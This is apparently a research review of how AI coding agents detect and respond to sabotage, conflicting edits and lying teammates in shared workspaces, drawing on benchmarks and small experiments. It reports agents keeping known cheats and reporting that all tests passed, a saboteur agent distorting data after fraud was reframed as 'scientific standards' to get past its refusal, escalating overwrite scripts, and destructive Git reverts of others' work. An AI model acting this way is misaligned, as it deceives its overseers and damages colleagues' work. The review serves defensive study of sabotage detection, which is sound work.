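Current AI agents notice some interference but miss much of it, and they often leave the damage in place even when they notice it. In one experiment, conflicting edits that appeared while agents were working cut the share of tasks they solved by 7.7 percentage points, mostly because the agents kept the bad code. The strongest models lost far less. A team of agents objected to hidden corruption but accepted it once the saboteur had documented it. Groups also often overlooked decisive facts that only one member knew. Most of these experiments used simulated users, scripted liars or small models, so they are weak evidence of how agents would fare against a capable saboteur.

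### A conflicting edit in the middle of a task

Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, changed code while agents were working on it. Their benchmark, SWE-Touch, uses 200 tasks in which an agent has to repair a real fault in an open-source project, and tests decide whether it succeeded. They prepared and delivered the edits as follows:

1. Three models attempted each task undisturbed, and the researchers noted which lines the models had read or changed. These lines probably mattered for the repair.
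2. A separate agent wrote a small edit to that part of the code, averaging seven changed lines. Its instructions asked for a plausible mistake and not for obvious sabotage.
3. The researchers checked that the edit got in the way. For 150 of the 192 edits, the tests still failed after they added the correct repair. For the other 42, the correct repair no longer fitted the altered file.
4. When the agent under test opened or changed the relevant lines, a program inserted the edit. A simulated user then sent a message vouching for it. This could happen up to three times per task, and by the third time the user was insisting that the agent stop reverting the edit.

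While A is adding its check for negative quantities to the billing program, an edit might appear that makes every quantity positive before the check runs. A's check would be correct but would never reject anything.

Tan and colleagues ran each of nine models three times, with and without the edits:

| Model | Solved undisturbed | Solved with conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
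| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

Skill at undisturbed work was a poor guide to resilience. MiniMax M2.7 ranked third when it worked alone and eighth when someone interfered.

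The interruption itself did little harm. As a control, the researchers gave seven of the models a small edit that advanced the repair, and their average success changed by 0.1 points. Conflicting edits lowered the same models' average by 7.2 points. The control edit came only once per task, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because a single conflicting edit lowered MiniMax M2.7's success by 12 points in a separate test.

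The researchers examined all 526 runs in which a model failed a task it had solved when undisturbed. GPT 5.5 classified what went wrong in each run without knowing which model had produced it. In 63.3% of the failures, the conflicting code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with something that was also wrong, and in 11.6% it had corrected only part of the problem.

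Unlike the models that deferred to the edit, Claude Opus 4.8 usually removed or revised it even when it failed the task. It did so in 79.3% of its failures, and the conflicting code survived in only 17.2%. MiniMax M2.7, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro removed or revised the edit in 15% to 18% of their failures, and the conflicting code survived in more than 70%. However, the percentages for Opus 4.8 come from far fewer failures. If a task counts as solved when most runs succeed, the edits caused Opus 4.8 to fail seven tasks and MiniMax M2.7 to fail 34.

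Among the nine models, those that challenged the edit more often tended to lose less. But in a sample of 90 runs, agents acted against the last edit in 64, and 18 of those 64 still failed.

The researchers also tried 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks with longer tasks. On DeepSWE, the success rates of the two leading models fell with the edits, from 56% to 46% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 64% to 56% for GPT 5.5. On SWE-Bench Pro, the edits didn't change either model's success rate. The drops on DeepSWE are uncertain because there were so few tasks and only two runs of each.

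### How much of this was deference to the user?

The agents had a reason to keep the bad code, since the person they were working for vouched for it. D has no such authority over A in the billing program. Tan and colleagues therefore provide a more relevant test in their runs with silent edits, in which the code changed and nobody mentioned it. They tried this on four models and compared it with sending only the messages. The figures show the change in percentage points from an undisturbed run:

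| Model | Messages only | Silent edits | Edits and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |

Silent edits lowered the four models' scores by about 4.3 points on average, and announced edits lowered them by about 4.6, so deference to the user's messages explains little of the loss. However, each setting ran only once, and only MiniMax M2.7's losses are well outside the usual variation between runs.

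An agent can also defer to code without knowing who wrote it, assuming that whatever is in a file is there for a reason. In runs where the agent said nothing about the change, it's unclear whether the agent saw the change and trusted it or never saw it. The program inserted the first edit just after the agent accessed the relevant code, so the agent had to look again to find it.

Agents sometimes notice a silent change without prompting. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* includes the record of an agent that was trying to speed up the training of a small language model, with helper agents in the same folder. *Relic* (2026) identifies the agent's model as GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent noted that "the code changed unexpectedly" and suspected a helper. Later it told its helpers to provide only analysis and not to edit files. The suspicion may have been wrong, but the precaution took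 little effort and would also have prevented accidental overwrites.

Other reactions are more dangerous. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes some cases in which researchers had rewritten code without changing what it did, and the coding agent decided that the code was "obfuscated" and restored the repository to an earlier state. In a shared workspace, such a false alarm could wipe out honest agents' work. Claude Opus 4.8 took a similar risk in SWE-Touch, where it typically removed the edit with Git commands that discard or set aside uncommitted changes. If A did this in a folder shared with C, C's uncommitted work could disappear too.

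### Noticing a fault and leaving it in

In one of its failures, Opus 4.8 was suspicious of the wrong thing. It was asked to fix a bug in Django, a web framework. The agent took the user's messages for an attempt to plant instructions, ignored them, and wrote what appears to have been the correct fix, but it never removed the code that had come with the messages. The final file contained the fix followed by three copies of the conflicting edit. The agent's own check still passed because it treated the faulty behaviour as the intended one.

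*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between noticing and repairing in newer models. In some of its tasks, the model under test takes over a job, including the files and messages, from a weaker model that has done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test. It passes if it repairs the work, tells the team and makes no false claims. Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 81% of these tasks, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% and Claude Opus 5.5 only 64%, or 79% when it reasoned for longer.

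Most of the failures involved code. The five models failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and the cheat was still in the final code in 44 of them. In many cases, the model had pointed out the cheat and kept it anyway. One project had a faulty test that required a wrong answer for a particular input, and the earlier model had added a line to supply that answer. Opus 5.5 called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and let the faulty test fail. In a similar task, where the earlier model had edited the test itself, Astra kept the edited test and Opus 5.5 restored the original.

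Wu and colleagues then showed models the diff of what the earlier model had changed:

| What the earlier model had done | Cheat survived without the diff | Cheat survived with the diff |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the test | 17 of 18 runs | 1 of 18 runs |
| Added a special case to the code | 22 of 24 runs | 16 of 24 runs |

This is encouraging for case 2, in which D edits B's test to hide the new rounding rule. An agent that reads the diff has a good chance of restoring the test, which would then fail and expose the fault. Agents probably found the special case harder to remove because removing it made a test fail, so the correct repair seemed to make the code worse.

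Wu and colleagues counted 5,094 failed runs across 18 models and all the kinds of teamwork they tested. In at least 45% of these runs, the model had already recognised the problem in one of its messages. For the five leading models, the figure was 62%. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) describes a similar failure in a game where a group gets its best result only if every member chooses "stag". One agent always promised to choose stag and never did. The honest agents' reasoning showed that they had noticed the broken promises, yet half of them kept choosing stag.

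Models also notice less when they are busy. Wu and colleagues gave three leading models tasks in which something in the shared workspace needed attention but was nobody's job, such as a colleague's order that had to go out before a price rise. The models acted in 92% of runs on a quiet day and 72% on a day full of other work. More reasoning usually helped, but Kimi K3.1 Pro used it on its own assignment, opened fewer files and missed more problems. An agent is therefore more likely to find damage if checking the workspace is part of its assigned job.

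The five leading models reported the problem every time a teammate falsified or hid a result and asked them to go along, but a saboteur can falsify or hide results without asking.

### One saboteur in a team of six

A team of agents might notice sabotage that a single agent misses. The essay *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes a small experiment in which six agents shared a workspace on a Linux machine. All ran OpenAI's small model gpt-5.1-codex-mini. They had to simulate three families of random networks, analyse the results and write a scientific report, which they believed would be published. One agent coordinated the work and randomly assigned the others to be three simulation leads, an analyst and an auditor.

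In six of the eleven runs, one agent other than the coordinator also received a secret briefing. It presented five distortions of the data and the report as "non-negotiable scientific standards" and warned the agent to be suspicious of its teammates. The experimenter used this framing because the model refused direct instructions to commit fraud. The saboteur therefore had reason to believe that it was improving the study, although the experimenter meant the changes to ruin it. Its teammates could see only its edits and its messages to them.

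The saboteur followed the briefing in all six runs, but the outcome depended on its role:

| Saboteur's role | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Built the distortions into the analysis and played down the findings | The auditor objected, then approved the work once the saboteur had documented it |
| Simulation lead, in one run | Distorted the code that produced the data | The auditor caught it before there was any output, and the team left the data out |
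| Simulation lead, in another run | Distorted the data again | The coordinator and the saboteur kept overwriting each other's work |
| Auditor | Inserted the distortion into all the main simulation scripts | Teammates reverted the changes, but the final data were corrupt |

In the first of the two runs with a simulation lead as saboteur, the team knew what was wrong but couldn't get it fixed. The coordinator demanded a correction six times, and the saboteur refused each time. The analyst then excluded the corrupted data, and the team submitted an incomplete study. This protected the results but let the saboteur block a third of the work.

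In the other run, the coordinator wrote a script that detected and reverted the saboteur's outputs, and the saboteur responded with a script that "corrected" everyone else's. The coordinator then had its script replace the saboteur's whole simulation program with a template whenever the two differed, and the saboteur tried to modify that script. Nobody had told either agent to automate the dispute. Agents given incompatible instructions in Anthropic's experiment escalated in a similar way.

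Meanwhile, the auditor built a log with the time of each change and held back the summaries because the saboteur could alter the data again at any time. This was perhaps the most useful response for a group without central control. A log lets others see which version of the data a result came from, though it doesn't stop a saboteur.

An honest auditor has to read other agents' code, but the saboteur acting as auditor also used its position to change that code. It altered the simulation code at least six times and outlasted its teammates. The billing program could avoid this by giving reviewers read-only access to every file.

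### Why an auditor approved documented corruption

In the role of analyst, the saboteur divided every measurement by log(n). If n is the number of nodes in a network, this can hide a real effect of network size. Suppose a measurement is twice as high in a network of 10,000 nodes as in one of 100. The logarithm of 10,000 is also twice that of 100, so the two values are equal after the division.

The auditor noticed the division and objected that it was undocumented. The saboteur then documented it, and the auditor confirmed that the numbers matched the stated formula and approved them. The saboteur noted in its private diary that it was still publishing only the altered values.

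The auditors mostly checked procedure. They asked whether a transformation was on record, whether the number of rows matched and whether the random-number settings followed the rules. They seldom asked whether the transformation had a scientific reason or changed the conclusions. The essay suggests that the auditors' instructions and the model's tendency to agree may have contributed to this.

Teams accepted distortions more readily when the saboteur defended them as sound method than when corrupted output appeared without explanation. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' tests of AI reviewers, plausible descriptions helped attacks get through. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), the hostile agent uses a related tactic, citing a correction in the team's shared records to justify an answer chosen in advance.

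In case 2, D could write in the program's documentation that tax always rounds down. An auditor that compared the code with this documentation would find no fault. To catch the change, it would have to check the code against the original requirement or ask what the change does to a customer's invoice.

Eleven runs of one small model on one task can show that these things happen, but not how often. The saboteur obeyed in all six of its runs, but one that obeyed only about 65% of the time would still have a 7.5% chance of doing that. The comparison between roles is even weaker because those six runs were split among three roles. The essay also gives no count of false accusations in the five runs without a saboteur, so it is unknown how well the auditors can tell a saboteur from an honest colleague.

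Larger studies have mostly measured how much damage bad agents do. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a testbed for attacks on agents that cooperate through shared message boards, and scores each attack by its effect on the group's goal. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Huang, Zhou and colleagues that introduced mistakes into agents' responses. Teams with a hierarchy lost 5.5% of their performance, and two other structures lost 10.5% and 23.7%. Letting agents challenge each other's outputs and adding a reviewer recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. This suggests that a bad member does more damage in a group of equals than in a hierarchy, but that much of the damage can be repaired if an agent is assigned to look for it.

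### A scout that lies

In a shared workspace, agents also depend on what others tell them about things they haven't seen. Anthropic tested whether models can work out that a source is lying. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, and learned about the world only from four scripted scouts. Each scout reported part of the truth, and their reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision, and the agent wasn't told that any scout might be unreliable.

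Suppose three scouts report on the same route. Two say that traffic moves at 60 km/h, and the third lies and says 30. The average is 50, so an agent that trusts everyone will prefer a second route at 55 km/h, even though the first is faster. An agent that notices that two scouts contradict the third can ignore the third and choose correctly. It can also discount that scout's later reports when it has no others to compare them with. With only two conflicting reports, the agent would know that one was false but not which.

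Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies, one that averages all the reports and one that ignores a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its routing decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models, which are smaller, fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible result, and this order held in all four scenarios.

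The test measures whether agents make good decisions, which they could do without identifying the liar. The liar was also simple. A saboteur that told the truth until one important moment would give the others no earlier contradictions to learn from.

### The member who was right

Anthropic's hidden-profile test, described in an earlier section, poses the opposite problem, because the agents have to believe something that only one of them knows. Four agents chose between options such as two job candidates, and only groups running Mythos 5 usually chose the better one. Each model's groups did this 400 times, so chance can't explain the difference.

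In such tasks, each agent's own evidence is misleading. Suppose all four agents know the same three points for candidate X, and each also knows a different point for candidate Y. Every agent sees three points for X and one for Y, but together they know three for X and four for Y. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) build their tasks this way in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. They don't tell the agents that each may have different information, and they check that a single agent with all the facts can find the answer.

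A group can fail at this because a member never mentions its own fact, not realising it is decisive, or because the member mentions it but gives way once the others seem to agree. An observer who saw only the final vote couldn't tell which had happened.

Stronger models may not solve the problem by themselves. Anthropic found that groups did better as its models improved. But according to *Consilience* (2026), Li, Naito and Shirado tested 15 models from four families, and neither size nor general reasoning ability reliably predicted success. Wu and colleagues' more recent results are better. The five leading models in their study passed 88% of the tests in which a teammate held the decisive fact, compared with 30% for open-weight models. That task is easier in one respect, because the model only has to keep asking until a scripted teammate reveals the fact. In Anthropic's groups, agents also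 had to recognise that their own facts mattered and convince three others.

### Why more suspicion can't solve both problems

Making agents more suspicious, to guard against lying scouts, can lead them to ignore useful information. Suppose they were told to ignore any claim that a second agent hasn't confirmed. In the example with the job candidates, only one agent knows each point in favour of Y, so the group would ignore all four. That would leave three points for X and none for Y, and the group would be certain to choose wrongly.

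Agents that believe everything have the opposite weakness. A dishonest agent among the four can withhold its point for Y and invent one for X, so the group counts four points for X and three for Y. Anthropic concludes that making agents more or less trusting can't fix both failures, because a change in either direction makes one of them worse.

Mythos 5 led both tests, however, so an agent can be good at both. It needs a way to treat contradicted claims differently from unconfirmed ones. The lying scout's reports conflict with what others saw, but nothing contradicts the points in favour of Y, so the right response to those points is to ask for the evidence. If B is the only agent that has read the rounding requirement, it can quote the sentence and say where to find it, and A and C can check it.

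This doesn't help when D lies only about things that nobody else can check. People often rely on reputation in such cases, but Anthropic points out that agents have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them. An agent that starts each session without memory can use D's past conduct as evidence only if the workspace keeps a record of it.

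## How can sabotage be told apart from accident and conflicting orders?

An agent can seldom tell from one damaged file whether the damage was sabotage, because honest agents often cause the same damage. If sabotage is rare, most alarms from even a fairly accurate detector are false. Better evidence includes what the suspect had seen before its edit, how it responds when the problem is explained, what else the edit achieves and whether the suspect hid it. None of this is conclusive, since a saboteur can act careless and an honest agent can have secret orders. The group's agents can repair damage without knowing its cause, but the cause affects how far they should trust the agent responsible.

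### How often honest agents damage each other's work

Agents that are trying to cooperate often fail. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks. In each task, both agents get their own copy of the same version of an open-source project, and each adds a different feature. The features are compatible, but in most tasks they involve the same code. The agents can message each other at any time, and they succeed if the merged program passes the tests for both features. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half as often as a single agent that added both features. In another test, with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30% with four.

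Messages reduced the number of merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate. The agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do.

The researchers read 50 failed attempts to find out why. In 42%, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as direct questions that nobody answered. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had. The check was missing from the merged program, and the agent's partner could easily have taken the report for a lie.

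Newer systems do much better. *Relic* describes a system in which agents turn repeated failures into rules for the whole team. Pairs of these agents solved 371 of 469 CooperBench tasks (79.1%), after the researchers had excluded the other 183 as broken. Some failures in the original study may therefore have come from faulty tasks. On 47 tasks, the pairs solved 28 and a single agent running the same model solved 26.

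Accidents are still common when recent models share a folder. Li and colleagues, who studied helper agents working in parallel, found coordination failures in 650 of their 1,062 runs, which used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Problems with shared files and merging made up the largest group, a third of all the failures. Many of the failures would look suspicious to an agent that saw only the result:

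| What another agent might notice | What had happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the job is missing | A helper stopped before it had finished | 128 |
| A finished output has different contents | Another agent wrote over it | 120 |
| Files or tools on the machine have changed | Helpers shared temporary folders or system programs | 54 |
| A report of success is unfounded | The main agent hadn't fully checked the combined work | 18 |
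| The code changed after passing its checks | An agent merged more work too late | 7 |

In one run, a helper replaced the machine's Git program, and later commands used the replacement. Another agent might reasonably have suspected an attempt to tamper with the project's history.

Coding agents from different products don't clearly conflict more often than agents from the same product. Subramanian and colleagues tried merging pairs of pull requests that agents had open at the same time. The text conflicted in 48 of 115 pairs from different products (41.7%) and 119 of 601 pairs from the same product (19.8%). Part of this gap may come from differences between projects. In 60 projects that had both kinds of pair, the rates were 43.3% and 28.3%, and a gap at least that large would arise about 8% of the time even if the product made no difference. The researchers deliberately oversampled pairs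 from different products, so the overall rates don't describe projects in general.

An agent can also appear responsible for a conflict in a file it never edited. In 79 of the 167 conflicts, the two pull requests had not changed any of the same files. Suppose C changes the tax file on the main branch, and D then starts a branch from main to work only on the invoice layout. If B edited the tax file on a branch started before C's change, merging B's branch with D's can produce a conflict in that file. The researchers managed to rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs with only each agent's own changes, and all 48 merged cleanly. B should therefore check who wrote the conflicting lines before blaming D.

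Git at least reports such conflicts, but an ordinary shared folder may not. In *Aegis OS*, Zhao (2026) had three coding agents write different changes directly to one file, and only the last agent's change survived. In ten further trials, two agents made incompatible changes to the same function, and the folder never gave a warning. Zhao's system caught all ten conflicts. It gives each agent a separate copy and, before accepting an edit, compares the agent's version with both the current file and the version the agent started from. It also caught ten cases in which one agent renamed a function while another added a call to the old name, because it tried to compile the result before accepting it. These trials are small and come from the system's own benchmark, but in ordinary folders the last save does generally overwrite earlier ones.

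An agent may also mistake a change made by its own code for sabotage. The agent in Prime Intellect's experiment suspected a helper when it noticed that shared code had changed. Kimi K3, another model in the experiment, had written a function that replaced the training script for each trial and restored it afterwards. An agent that forgot about such a function could see its code change "unexpectedly" even though no helper had touched it.

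### What an alarm is worth

Gosmar and Dahl tested a message monitor that caught 83.8% of attacks and flagged 11.4% of harmless messages. Suppose the group has an equally accurate detector for changes, and 1% of changes are sabotage. Out of 10,000 changes, the detector would flag about 84 of the 100 acts of sabotage and 1,129 of the 9,900 harmless changes. About 7% of its alarms (84 of 1,213) would therefore be sabotage.

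Further alarms about the same change can raise this figure quickly. Sabotage is about 7.35 times as likely as a harmless change to set off the detector (83.8 divided by 11.4), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of sabotage by 7.35. The odds start at 1 to 99:

- After one alarm they are 7.35 to 99, a 7% chance.
- After two they are 54 to 99, a 35% chance.
- After three they are 397 to 99, an 80% chance.

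Alarms are independent if, for a given kind of change, one alarm doesn't make another more likely. Alarms about one agent seldom meet this condition. If the detectors react to any change in the tax code and D's honest task is to update the tax code, all of them may raise an alarm for the same innocent reason. In the extreme case, where the later alarms only repeat the first, the chance of sabotage after three alarms is still only 7%.

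The group also has to count the checks that found nothing. If two independent detectors flag D's change and a third doesn't, the chance of sabotage is only about 9%. An honest agent that makes 20 changes has about a 40% chance of setting off at least three false alarms, even if the alarms are independent, so three alarms over 20 changes are much weaker evidence of sabotage than three alarms about one change.

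The 1% base rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of changes that are sabotage | Chance of sabotage after one alarm | After three independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 28% |
| 1% | 7% | 80% |
| 10% | 45% | 98% |

Confirming that a change did damage makes sabotage more likely, but an accident or conflicting orders may still be the more likely cause. Suppose 1% of changes are sabotage, all sabotage does damage, and one in 20 honest changes does too. Then 10,000 changes include 100 damaging acts of sabotage and 495 damaging accidents or conflicts, so a damaging change has about a 17% chance of being sabotage.

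A closer investigation may not settle the matter either. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had an expert carry out 10 research projects honestly and then produce 12 sabotaged versions. Human auditors had 90 minutes for each version they examined, with help from AI models and a log of file changes and commands. They rated a sabotaged version as more suspicious than an honest one only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the projects they flagged would be sabotaged.

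Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 73% and 74% on the same test without running any experiments, though their lead over the humans could be due to chance. The saboteur was a skilled human who already knew the honest results, so a less capable agent might be easier to catch.

### Four signs and what they suggest

The agents can learn more by asking questions to which the possible causes give different answers. Applied to D's edits in the billing program, the typical answers are:

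| Question | Lost update | Honest mistake | Conflicting orders | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had D seen the newer version? | No | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Does the change recur after an explanation? | Not once D updates its copy | Seldom | Often, until the users agree | Often, perhaps in another form |
| Does the change serve another task? | D's intended edit does, but the loss doesn't | D believes so | Yes | No, or only as a cover story |
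| Did D conceal it? | No | No, though its description may be wrong | Not usually | Often |

Like alarms, these answers shift the odds of sabotage but may not be independent of other signs. An agent that hides a change will probably also refuse to explain it, so the two signs shouldn't count as separate evidence.

### Had the editor seen the newer version?

In case 1, D restores the file as it was before A added a check for negative quantities. If D was working from a copy without A's check, a lost update is the obvious explanation. In Git, A can look for its own commit among those leading up to D's. If it is there, D's copy included the check at some point. For an ordinary folder, A can find this out from the snapshot Aegis OS keeps of the project as each agent last received it.

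But D may have merged A's commit automatically without opening the file. Even a direct message to D may not prevent a mistake, because many of the failures in CooperBench happened after an agent had clearly told its partner about its work. Evidence that D had the newer version therefore makes a lost update less likely, but doesn't rule out a mistake.

A log of the files D opened would be stronger evidence, though A may have to ask D's user for it. If D opened the file after A's edit, ran an order for minus three items and saw the program reject it, D almost certainly knew about the check.

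### Does it happen again after an explanation?

A can restore the check, explain why the program needs it, and ask D to reply before changing it again. An agent that removed the check by accident has no reason to remove it a second time. If D removes it again, conflicting orders and sabotage both become more likely, but A can't tell which is the cause from the repetition alone.

Repetition can also have an innocent cause. CyberBot II, the Wikipedia bot whose faulty edits another bot kept repairing, repeated the same damage because of a bug. An AI agent may start its next session with no memory of A's explanation, so before drawing a conclusion, A should confirm that the session that removed the check had received the explanation.

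Putting the explanation in a file that every new session reads may help, but agents don't always follow written rules. *Relic* describes an experiment that gave new agents rules from an earlier project. Their software scored 25.4% for correct behaviour without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could read them, and 41.2% when the system also built them into how it assigned and checked work. If D ignores a note, the group could make the merge fail whenever the program accepts a negative order, so that an honest agent would find out about the problem even if it had missed the note.

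A saboteur can pass this test by apologising and doing different damage next time. It also learns from the explanation which change the others noticed. The agents therefore need to check D's later edits for the same effect, such as invoices that are too low, and not just for changes to the same lines of code.

### Does the change serve another task?

If D's instructions conflict with A's, D needs something that A's check prevents. A can test this by offering a version that satisfies both, such as one that rejects negative orders but has a separate way to record returns. If D's user only needs to record returns, D should be able to accept this. If D rejects every workable compromise, its explanation becomes less convincing.

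A saboteur can pass this test with a well-chosen cover story. D could ask for a feature that requires removing the check, and then any compromise that satisfied D would also let false invoices through. A would have to find out whether D's user wants the feature.

An honest agent can also fail the test. D's user may have told it to remove the check without saying why, in which case D can't tell whether the compromise would be acceptable. D's refusal then shows only that its instructions are narrow, and A should ask D's user. It's worth asking before assuming hostility, since Anthropic's agents with incompatible instructions mistook each other for saboteurs.

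The most direct evidence would be the instructions D received and its reasoning before the edit. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, uses both. Its evaluators check whether the user asked for the harm or left the agent no reasonable alternative, then read the agent's reasoning to see whether the harm was its goal or a mistake it made while pursuing a harmless one.

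In the billing program, reasoning such as "the test is out of date, so I'll update it" would suggest a mistake, while "change the test so that B won't notice" would suggest sabotage. But D's user may withhold or falsify the reasoning, and even a genuine record may leave out some of what led to the edit.

### Did the editor hide the change?

Concealment points most strongly to sabotage when it requires an extra step that no honest task needs. If D describes its rounding change as a spelling correction, or gives B and C contradictory signed accounts of it, carelessness is a less likely explanation.

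A false description may still be an honest mistake. CyberBot II labelled its damage as repairs, and the CooperBench agent that reported a missing check as complete may have believed it. B should check whether D had information that contradicted its description. The description is much more suspicious if D ran the program, saw that tax had fallen and then wrote "no change in behaviour" than if D had never run it.

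File dates can mislead as well. Aegis OS looks for edits only in files whose size or modification time has changed. Zhao warns that an agent could hide an edit by keeping the size the same and restoring the old time, although the system then wouldn't pass the edit on to the shared project. In an ordinary folder, a restored time isn't clear evidence of concealment, because some copying tools preserve modification times. D could also produce one by copying back an old version of the file.

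A saboteur may also act openly. In the team of six, the analyst documented its distortion and the auditor approved it. Openness is therefore weaker evidence against sabotage when D knows that the others accept any change with a plausible explanation.

### A saboteur who poses as careless

A saboteur can imitate a lost update by deliberately working from an old copy. In case 1, D could wait for A to add the check, save an older version over it, and apologise when A complains. The history would show that D's copy was out of date. D would restore the check when asked, could point to an ordinary task, and would appear to have hidden nothing, so all four signs would suggest an accident.

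Shenoy and colleagues' saboteur also made choices that an honest researcher could have made. In one project, the saboteur trained a model on 10,000 examples instead of the 20,000 used in the honest version, which weakened the effect under study. The rules also allowed the saboteur to choose poor outside resources or rely on existing bugs in other people's code. A reviewer who checked the edits only for obvious destruction would miss all of these methods.

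The pattern over many edits can be more revealing. Suppose D makes five separate rounding mistakes that all lower the tax. If honest mistakes were equally likely to raise or lower it, the chance of all five lowering it would be 1 in 32. That figure doesn't apply if all five come from one misunderstanding, such as a belief that tax always rounds down. B can check for this by explaining the rule to D and seeing whether later mistakes still lower the tax.

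Lost updates need a similar comparison. If D repeatedly overwrites A's check but never anything else, that looks suspicious, but accidents would produce the same pattern if the check is in the only file that D and A both edit. The agents have to compare D's record with those of other agents doing similar work, and count the times D could have overwritten something but didn't.

A saboteur that acts only once leaves no pattern. If D overwrites the check once, just before a large false invoice goes through, the other agents may never be able to show that it wasn't an accident. Shenoy and colleagues found some evidence that auditors identified the sabotage less often when the saboteur could choose which experiments to attack.

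### An honest agent under secret orders

Secret orders can make an honest agent look guilty. Suppose D's user is preparing an unannounced returns service and tells D to allow negative quantities but keep the reason secret. D has seen A's check for negative quantities, removes it again after A explains it, names no other task, and leaves the reason out of its commit message. All four signs suggest sabotage, but D only wants to record returns, and any damage to A's work is a side effect.

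D can keep its instruction secret without deceiving anyone. It can say, "I have an instruction that I can't share," and describe accurately what the edit does. It can also change no more than necessary and accept a compromise that allows returns. Secrecy wouldn't justify a false claim that A's check was causing crashes. But a saboteur can also say that it has confidential instructions, so someone entitled to see D's orders, such as a person whom both users trust, may have to verify the claim.

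If the secret order is to ruin the tax calculation and D's user confirms that D followed instructions, that would show where the order came from but not that the edit was harmless.

The order may also come from someone other than D's user. *Who Owns This Agent?* classifies harm by what the operator, the person or organisation running the agent, intended, so it counts harm as unintentional when an agent follows instructions planted in outside content. Suppose D reads a document in which an attacker has planted an instruction to corrupt the tax calculation, and D obeys. D has acted on purpose, but its user can truthfully deny having ordered it. The group therefore has to find out what D had read as well as what its user said. Replacing D wouldn't be enough, because a new agent might read the same document and do the same thing.

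An agent can take part in sabotage while believing it is helping, as the saboteur in the team of six may have done. A reviewer looking for hostile intent in that agent's reasoning might have found none.

### When intent matters and when harm is enough

The agents don't need to know D's motive to decide whether an edit should stay. If the program charges 19 cents of tax when the written requirement is 20, B should correct it whether D was careless, following orders or hostile. A harmless edit can stay even if D meant it to do damage, but the failed attempt is still a reason to examine D's other work.

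The agents can also take precautions without knowing the motive. Working in separate copies and testing changes before merging them protect against both accidents and sabotage, and add little work for honest agents.

Intent matters more when the group has to predict what D will do next. Ordinary tests have a fair chance of finding a careless agent's other errors, but a saboteur will look for places the tests don't cover. If sabotage is likely, the others should recheck D's earlier edits with new tests and stop relying on its reports or approvals. If the cause is conflicting orders, the users have to agree on what the program should do. Excluding D wouldn't resolve the conflict, because its user could send another agent with the same instructions.

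The evidence needed also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. At a 7% chance of sabotage, excluding D makes sense only if keeping a saboteur would do more than about 13 times as much harm as losing an honest agent. At 80%, it makes sense even if keeping a saboteur would do only a little over a quarter as much harm. These figures assume that the group must either exclude D or leave its access unchanged, but it can often pause a single action instead. If D is about to delete the only backup of the invoices, a short delay would barely hinder an honest agent and could prevent irreversible damage.

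## What happens when agents act on a suspicion?

Agents that act on a wrong suspicion can cause the sabotage they suspected. In an experiment by Anthropic, copies of one model with conflicting instructions mistook each other for saboteurs and retaliated, although agents running Mythos 5 nearly always agreed to a truce eventually. Every response to a suspicion does some harm if the suspicion is wrong, and a saboteur can exploit every one of them, for instance by framing an innocent agent. Agents also can't rely on each other to raise the alarm. After one real incident, investigators searched the records of about 1,300 agents and found none that had told a human what the others were doing.

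### Three agents and one program

Anthropic based its experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Each run had three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). All three had to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, but each in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and did 120 runs per model.

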